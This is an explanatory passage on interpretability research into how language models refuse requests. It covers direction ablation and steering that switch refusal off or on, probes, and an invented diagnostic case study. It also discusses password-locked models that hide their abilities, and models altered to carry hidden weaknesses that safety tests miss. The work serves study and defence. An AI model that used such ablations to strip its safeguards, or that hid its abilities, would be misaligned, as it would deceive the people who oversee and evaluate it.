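*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) argued that one direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. Removing it largely stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

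That is good evidence of a point where refusal can be switched on and off, but it doesn't show that only one mechanism is behind refusal. Suppose a smoke detector and a burglar alarm share a bell. Disconnecting the bell silences both, and connecting it to a battery makes it ring when neither has been triggered, but neither test shows how many detectors are wired to the bell.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal. These included refusals to produce hate speech or help with crimes, but also replies to incomplete questions, to requests for things the model can't do, and to questions that treat it as human. In a Gemma model, the directions for two different kinds typically had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6. Some pairs were almost perpendicular, while hate speech and help with crimes had a cosine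 of 0.92.

A cosine around 0.5 is weaker evidence of a common refusal signal than it seems. For most of the 11 kinds, the researchers subtracted the average activation of the same pool of harmless prompts. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the averages for two kinds of refused request and $b$ the average for the harmless pool. If all three have length one and are perpendicular, so that they have nothing in common, then

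$$\cos(a_1 - b,\; a_2 - b) = \frac{b^{\top} b}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = 0.5$$

The shared baseline alone produces this similarity. It can't account for a similarity of 0.92, but it could account for much of the similarity between, say, refusing to write hate speech and declining to answer an incomplete question. Son and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each kind of refusal its own controls.

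Steering gives better evidence that the directions share something. All of them made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. At one moderate strength, Gemma refused 82% of harmless requests when steered with the direction for professional advice, but only 38% with the direction for questions that treat the model as human. When Joad and colleagues doubled the strength of the second direction, Gemma refused 66% of harmless requests and all harmful ones. The direction for help with crimes had almost the same effect at the original strength, with 66% of harmless and 98% of harmful requests refused. The directions differ in how strongly they act but seem to move the two refusal rates along one path, as Allen and Cocchini's plot would show for a single resource. However, refusals of harmful requests were already close to 100%, so there was little room for the paths to differ.

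The ablations suggest that different kinds of refusal rely on a shared component and some specialized ones. Removing a direction for one kind of refusal usually changed only a minority of refusals in a mixed set, whereas removing a direction that reflected all 11 kinds changed 70% to 87% of them, depending on the model. In separate tests, removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but had a smaller effect on other refusals, 30% to 50% of which remained.

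Joad and colleagues conclude that the kinds of refusal differ mainly in how the model refuses, not in whether it does. For example, steering along the direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while the hate speech direction produced moral judgments. They trace this to a core of features that many kinds of refusal share and a larger number of specialized ones. The size of the core is uncertain. In one comparison, they listed the 1,000 features most associated with each kind and found that any two lists shared most of their features. But a typical activation uses far fewer than 1,000 features, so the lower parts of these lists may be mostly features that have little to do with refusal.

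### A crossover between two kinds of refusal

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, report the crossover that the other studies lack. They compared requests for harmful content with questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?", and removed features associated with each kind of prompt from a Gemma model.

| Features removed | Harmful requests refused | Questions about the model refused |
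|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful content | 55% | 100% |
| Questions about the model | 95% | 35% |

Removing random features had no effect. The study used at most 20 test requests of each kind. If it used 20, the differences between the two ablations would be statistically significant in both columns.

The result depends on how refusals are counted. The counts in the table are based on characteristic phrases, which can disappear even if the model still withholds the information. A language model also rated how far each reply complied, on a scale from 0 to 5. Removing the harmful-content features raised the rating for harmful requests by 0.85. Removing the other features raised the rating for questions about the model by only 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.15 to 0.55. Formal refusals had mostly turned into evasive answers. The ratings therefore provide clear evidence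 for only one half of the crossover.

Khindkar and Povarova favor the view that the model has two separate refusal circuits, rather than two detectors that feed a single refusal stage, because the two sets of features have their effects at different depths. The layer results fit a single refusal stage at least as well, since two detectors could also sit at different depths. In a late layer, removing the harmful-content features raised compliance by 0.75 for harmful requests and by 0.65 for questions about the model, as damage close to a shared stage would.

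Khindkar and Povarova's results support Joad and colleagues' finding about style. Adding a harmful-content direction changed the reason the model stated for refusing, but the model would have refused anyway. When they added the direction to questions about the model itself, it still refused more than 80% of them, but words such as "dangerous" and "illegal" rose from about 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With random directions, the rate was 1.1 to 2.2.

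### What joint impairment leaves open

An association between two deficits is weak evidence of a common cause in patients and of entanglement in a model. If an ablation impairs both refusal and the judgment of harm, their directions may overlap, a later step may use both, or the ablation may have been large enough to disrupt everything. The link may also be deliberate, as in models trained with *HARC* to tie refusal to harmfulness.

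A researcher can test whether a signal mixes two features by varying them independently in the input. The scores below are invented. A model with any of these signals refuses when the score is above 1.

| Request | Clean harm signal | Harm mixed with violent words | Violent words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a frozen program | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill a frozen program | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Make sure a neighbor's dog never wakes up | 2 | 2 | 0 |
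| Kill a neighbor's dog | 2 | 4 | 2 |

With either faulty signal, the model refuses the request to kill the program. Of the two, only the mixed signal also detects the threat to the dog, which contains no violent word, so a model with that signal has learned something about harm. A model whose signal responds only to violent words has not learned the feature. Most natural requests resemble the first and last rows, where all three signals give the right answer.

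If the signal is mixed, the researcher should train a new probe on a balanced set of such requests. A probe that responds to harm but not to violent words would show that the activations contain a separable harm signal, as Schwarz's matched pairs did. The fault would then be in which signal the refusal computation uses. If no such probe works, the features may be more deeply mixed, though a failed probe can't prove this.

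Overlap between two directions has its own test. In the example with a cosine of 0.6, the part of $v$ that is perpendicular to $u$ is

$$w = \frac{v - 0.6\,u}{0.8}$$

Removing $w$ instead of $v$ removes 64% of the lack-of-knowledge signal without changing any reading along $u$. If refusals of harmful requests fell when the researcher removed $v$ but recover when only $w$ is removed, overlap is a likely cause. They might also recover because removing $w$ does less damage overall, so the researcher should compare the two ablations at strengths that impair the lack-of-knowledge task equally. If refusals still fall when only $w$ is removed, the interaction probably happens later.

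Intervening at different depths can show where two entangled features interact. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* reports that steering a model towards a compliant personality suppressed refusal. Refusal returned when the researchers restored its signal in the late layers or removed the personality signal there, which places the interaction in those layers. Examining either feature alone would not have revealed the interaction.

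A shared component is the easiest of the four possibilities to confirm. Suppose ablating a whole attention head impairs both refusal and arithmetic. If removing one direction from the head's output impairs only refusal, and removing another impairs only arithmetic, the head carries two separable signals. Ablating the whole head removes both, much as a stroke can destroy two neighboring brain areas.

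## Which set of tests separates the four causes?

A researcher can't tell from a list of wrong refusals and wrong answers which of the four causes to look for. Aziz and colleagues recommend checking whether a model represents harm before choosing a repair. This check is one of six tests that together narrow down the cause. The table shows the result to expect from each test if all the failures have the same single cause. "The probe's direction" is the direction along which a controlled probe separates harmful from harmless requests among the failures.

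| Test | Missing information | Unlearned feature | Unread representation | Entangled representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed judges with the same input | Can't tell the requests apart | Succeed | Succeed | Succeed |
| Controlled probe | AUC near 0.5 | AUC near 0.5 | High AUC | Score also follows the other feature |
| Steering failed cases along the probe's direction | No direction to use | No direction to use | Little more effect than a random direction | Corrects some errors and causes others |
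| Ablation on successful cases | No evidence about the failures | Little evidence about the failures | Shows whether refusal ever uses the probe's direction | Correct refusals and false alarms fall together |
| Side effects on a second discrimination | None expected | None expected | No more than from a random direction | Clear impairment |
| Training needed for repair | No amount works without more context | About as much as for an invented feature | Little | Little, if the examples vary the two features separately |

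The table has no column for a badly placed threshold because the model uses its signal in that case. The steering test can reveal it, since adding a fixed amount of the harm direction makes the model refuse many more harmful requests before it starts refusing harmless ones.

The last row needs the most care. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models on whole games but withheld the training signal for replies to check. When they restored it, the models reached a set level of skill with less than 0.8% of the training text that a new model needed, or 3.1% to 7.5% counting a warm-up on other moves. Such fast learning does not show that the models already had the skill. Before the signal was restored, one of them gave about half of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a normally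 trained model. It had learned a lot about which moves players prefer, but not to get out of check reliably.

A control rule gives a fairer comparison. Marosi and Antal created one by scrambling the correct replies in a fixed way, which made it as hard for a new model to learn as the real rule. The partly trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much text to learn the scrambled rule as the real one, so they had already learned something relevant to the real rule, though not necessarily the rule itself. Repair also took less training as the models improved at everything else, which is another reason not to rely on a fixed number of examples.

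A repair that takes a lot of training is ambiguous too, because the model may already have had the ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to hide abilities unless the prompt contained a password. A single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability on tasks with long answers, but multiple-choice questions required a few hundred. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning recovered little of the hidden ability in some models of this kind.

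### Four pairs that are easy to confuse

When a probe doesn't find a distinction, the model may not have learned it, or the probe may have missed it. The usual controls don't help here because they guard against the opposite error, crediting a model with something the probe supplied (*Exposure is not manifestation*, 2026). A weak signal can still be important. *Representation biases* (2025) found that models represent some features much more strongly than others that play similar roles in their behavior. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which separates facts a model never stored from facts it can't recall, acknowledges that its tests may miss a stored fact.

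The best way to test whether a model has learned a feature is to look for the knowledge outside the probe. If the model can explain a slang term when asked, or if training on half of the terms improves its handling of the rest, it had learned something that the probe missed. No test can prove that the model never learned the feature, so when it fails all of them, an unlearned feature is only the most likely explanation.

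To test whether a signal is unread or merely weak, researchers can compare a probe with the model's own preference between two answers. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) makes a similar comparison using sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", where John is the one leaving although Mary's name is closer to the verb. A small Qwen model chose the right person in 25% of these sentences, while the best probe was right about 90% of the time. The model did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so a weak signal can't be the whole explanation. It seems to have preferred the name nearest the verb. However, the comparison rests on 24 sentences, and the probe's score is the best from many layers and combinations of words.

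The choice of answer words can distort this test. Villuri and colleagues found that even neutral labels such as "A" and "B" can reverse a model's preference. With one order of the options, the AUC for a 4-billion-parameter model's preference fell to 0.03, which is almost perfectly backwards. A researcher should try several sets of labels before concluding that the information doesn't reach the answer.

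Some researchers ask the model questions about a situation instead of using a probe. If it answers them correctly and then acts wrongly, it seems to have ignored what it knew. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) gives a condition for drawing that conclusion. Let $S$ be a group of situations with the same correct answers to the questions, and let $G(s)$ be the acceptable actions in situation $s$. At least one action must be acceptable in all of them:

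$$\bigcap_{s \in S} G(s) \neq \emptyset$$

Suppose a model correctly answers that a message is about a safe and that the sender doesn't have the code. Both answers are the same for an owner and a burglar, but the right replies differ, so the answers aren't enough to determine the right reply and the condition fails. The model's mistake could then be due to missing information. Meeting the condition would show only that the answers are enough, not that the model uses them.

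If removing a signal changes nothing, the model may not use it, or another signal may back it up. To check for a backup, the researcher can remove the signal together with other candidates. Suppose refusals stay at 90% without signal A and at 90% without signal B, but fall to 25% without both. Either signal alone is then enough to keep refusals at 90%, though this doesn't reveal which one the intact model relied on. If removing both has no effect, a third signal may be the backup, so the test can't prove that no backup exists.

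*Entangled, or located together?* Removing one direction at a time from a shared component usually separates these two causes, but the researcher needs a fair way to compare the damage. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measured the severity of each ablation by how much it changed the model's next-token probabilities, which favors neither of the two abilities under study. The paper still withdrew its index of which ability each component served more, because the result depended on the scales of the two scores.

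Comparing each score with its own random baseline avoids that problem. Suppose removing the harm direction lowers refusals by 60 points and arithmetic by 2, while removing random directions of equal severity lowers arithmetic by 1 to 3. Then harm and arithmetic probably just share a location. If arithmetic fell by 20 points instead, their directions might overlap, or a later step might use both.

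### A worked diagnosis

A shipping company's assistant should answer questions about cargo and refuse to help with smuggling. (The company and all the numbers are invented.) When customers type requests themselves, it refuses 95% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. When they paste in an email, it refuses 5% of each. A researcher collects 200 harmful and 200 harmless emails whose true purpose is known from customs investigations.

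Customs officers read the same emails without seeing the investigations. They correctly classify 347 of 360 emails but only 20 of the other 40, which say little more than "Please make the change we discussed." That is no better than guessing, so these 40 emails lack the necessary information. The assistant needs to see the earlier conversation to classify them, and the researcher leaves them out of the remaining tests.

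The next test uses a probe trained on typed requests, with controls for length and topic. It has an AUC of 0.94 on 280 emails in ordinary language and 0.52 on 80 emails in dock slang. The model apparently represents harm in the ordinary emails and may not have learned the slang.

The model's preference for refusing has an AUC of only 0.54 on the ordinary emails, so moving its threshold would hardly help. Steering along the probe's direction raises refusals of harmful emails from 5% to 8%, while steering along random directions raises them to 7%. This suggests that the harm signal affects refusal in typed requests but not in emails.

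Ablation on successful cases changes the diagnosis. If refusal uses the harm signal in typed requests, removing that signal should greatly reduce refusals, but they fall only from 95% to 93%. The model's accuracy on a separate question about harm drops to chance, which confirms that the ablation worked. When the researcher instead removes a direction that responds to telltale words such as "undeclared" and leaves the harm signal in place, refusals fall to 8%. The harm signal evidently can't produce many refusals alone.

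The model had not been using its harm signal even when it refused correctly. It had been relying on telltale words, which appeared in the typed requests but were missing from most of the emails. If this explanation is right, the model should also miss harmful typed requests without those words. The researcher writes 100 such requests, and the model refuses 9. A developer who had trained the model only on emails might have left this fault in place.

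Ablation adds no information about the other 120 emails, because the researcher has found no signal to remove that separates the harmful ones from the harmless ones.

The planned repair is to make refusal depend on the harm signal. This would be a mistake if the signal also responded to dangerous but legal cargo, so the researcher tests the signal on requests that vary legality and cargo independently. An illegal purpose raises the harm score by 2.0, and dangerous cargo raises it by 0.2. Removing the signal's direction lowers the model's accuracy at labeling dangerous goods from 90% to 89%, the same effect as removing random directions. If dangerous cargo had raised the score by 1.5, the repaired assistant might have refused honest importers of fireworks.

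About 40 examples are enough to link the harm signal to refusal. The model needs about 50 examples to learn each slang term, almost as many as the 55 it needs to learn an invented one, so it probably knew little about the slang before.

The slang emails have two causes of failure at once. The model doesn't understand the terms, and it wouldn't act on the harm if it did. The researcher tries each repair separately and then both together:

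| Training | Harmful ordinary emails refused | Harmful slang emails refused | Probe AUC on slang emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 0.52 |
| Meanings of the slang | 5% | 6% | 0.91 |
| Link from harm signal to refusal | 92% | 7% | 0.52 |
| Both | 92% | 87% | 0.91 |

Refusals of harmless emails stay below 8% throughout. Refusal rates alone would suggest that neither repair does much for the slang emails, and a researcher might wrongly reject both diagnoses. The probe shows that teaching the slang worked and that another fault remained. The 87% is also about what we would expect from two successive steps. If the model recognizes harm in 95% of the harmful slang emails and refuses 92% of those, it refuses 0.95 × 0.92 ≈ 87% of all harmful slang emails.

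### Could a different structure give the same results?

Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, asks when patterns of lost and spared abilities can identify the structure of the mind. He draws each theory as a diagram in which arrows connect inputs, modules and outputs. Damage deletes modules or arrows, and a patient loses an ability if the damage cuts any route that ability needs. Glymour generously assumes that researchers will eventually see every pattern of loss that is possible under the true diagram. A method succeeds if it eventually settles on the right diagram, even if nobody can be sure when that has happened.

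For example, people can repeat or write down a word they hear, and read aloud or copy a word they see. Suppose all four abilities pass through one shared module. Damage to the reading input would then stop a patient from both reading aloud and copying. Damage to the speech output would stop both reading aloud and repeating. No injury could remove reading aloud alone, so one patient with only that deficit would rule out this arrangement.

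This method can distinguish many diagrams, but not all. If one module sends all its output to a second module, which has no other input, losing either one removes the same abilities, so no set of patients could show whether there are two modules or one.

The problem gets much worse if damage can be partial and some abilities demand more of a module than others. If reading aloud is the most demanding of the four, a mild injury to the shared module could remove it alone, and the patient who had ruled out the diagram would then fit it. Glymour calls the project "hopeless" on these assumptions alone. He argues that neuropsychology's conclusions depend almost entirely on showing which abilities demand the most of each module, though he doesn't reject the field.

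Recognizing harm and acting on it are also consecutive steps, so refusal rates alone can't show which has failed. Access to a model's internals removes much of this difficulty, because a researcher can measure and change the signal between the steps, and vary the strength of an ablation to see which task fails first. Asking the model whether a request could cause harm also helps, because that answer may depend on recognizing harm but not on the decision to refuse. Bub and Bub suggested that researchers could identify the whole diagram of modules and their connections if every module had its own input and output. Glymour thought this was probably right but "extraordinarily optimistic" about patients.

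Even full access to a network's internals doesn't guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to report whether exactly one of two inputs was on. The network was small enough for them to check every possible subnetwork. They found 85 that performed the task perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. Larger networks had many more explanations, while networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer, at least up to four tasks.

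These networks are far simpler than a language model, but the study gives no reason to think the problem disappears in larger ones. It matters less for diagnosis than one might expect from the numbers, because two accounts can differ on which units perform each logical step and still agree that the distinction is present at a certain layer and that changing it changes the answer. The developer would choose the same kind of repair under either account. A claim that one attention head is at fault is less secure, since another set of components might explain the behavior equally well.

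### Do behavioral safety metrics track internal structure?

*When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye et al., 2026) shows that two models can behave almost identically on safety tests and differ greatly inside. The researchers altered copies of three small safety-trained models to give each a hidden weakness. The altered versions complied with 0% to 5% of direct harmful requests, and the originals with 0% to 13%. A probe trained on the originals to tell refusals from harmful replies scored almost perfectly on both sets of models.

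Changing the activations revealed a difference between the altered models and the originals. A small change optimized to produce compliance succeeded on 54% to 86% of prompts in the altered models and 3% to 48% in the originals. Random changes of the same size succeeded on at most 12%. Harmful fine-tuning made the altered models largely compliant within 5 training steps, compared with 10 to 25 for the originals.

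This is good evidence that refusal rates can fail to reflect a model's internal structure. The evidence against probes is narrower. The probe used activations from the model's replies, but the weakness was visible at the last token of the prompt, so a different probe might have found it.

Jiang and colleagues built the weakness deliberately, so their result doesn't show that ordinary training produces it. They ran similar tests on four released safety-trained models and found no large difference between targeted and random changes. The clearest difference was in a Qwen model, which complied with 16 of 60 harmful prompts after steering along a harmful direction and 8 of 60 after steering along a random one.

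### Can researchers recover a cause they planted?

Jiang and colleagues could judge their tests because they knew what was wrong with their models. Researchers who infer the function of brain areas from injuries rarely know the correct answer. *Deep Variational Lesion-Deficit Mapping* (2023) explains that they therefore check their methods on simulated injuries, where the answer is known, and that how much reassurance these checks provide depends on the range of cases they cover.

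The largest such check on language models, *Pando* (2026), had mixed results. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by hidden rules that used one to four of ten listed facts. Another AI saw ten decisions by each model and had to predict the rest, with or without the output of a tool for examining the model's internals.

When the models had not been trained to explain their decisions, the predictions were 75.0% accurate without a tool. Tools that measure how sensitive a decision is to each fact raised this to between 77.9% and 79.7%. The other internal tools gave no reliable benefit.

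Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what the tools measure. One unsuccessful tool applies the model's output step to its middle layers. Its scores depended more on which fact the model represented than on whether the model used that fact in its decision. The first factor explained 47% of the variation in the scores, and the second explained only another 2%. For the best sensitivity tool, the figures were 3% and 56%.

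*AuditBench* (2026) planted hidden behaviors in 56 models and had an AI investigator look for them. Tools that examined a model's internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only prompted the model. Both benchmarks test whether a method can find a rule or a habit, which is a different task from explaining why a model fails to draw a distinction.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, 2020), which predates the current generation of chatbots, comes closer to diagnosing a cause. It tested explanation methods on several kinds of planted fault, including misleading backgrounds and wrongly labeled training examples. The methods could diagnose the misleading background but could not conclusively identify the wrong labels. People who used the explanations to look for defective models failed to find them, and relied mainly on the models' predictions rather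 than the explanations.

No published study seems to have planted all four causes in language models and checked whether probes and ablations recover the right one. Much of what such a study would need already exists. Withholding training, as Marosi and Antal did, could produce an unlearned feature. Locking a capability behind a password, as Greenblatt and colleagues did, could produce something close to an unread representation. Researchers could create missing information by deleting the deciding sentence from each request, and entanglement by training on data in which harm and another feature nearly always occur together.

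A second team would then diagnose the models without knowing which cause each one had. With 40 models, ten per cause, guessing would identify about 10 correctly. The study should also include models with two planted causes and models with only a badly placed threshold, to see whether the team wrongly assigns one of the four causes to them.

The planting method could affect the result. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes retraining one of the *Pando* models in a way that preserved more of its general abilities. With the same tool, recovery of its hidden rule then rose from 0.56 to 0.76. Researchers would therefore need to plant each cause in several ways, or they might learn only which training method leaves the clearest traces.
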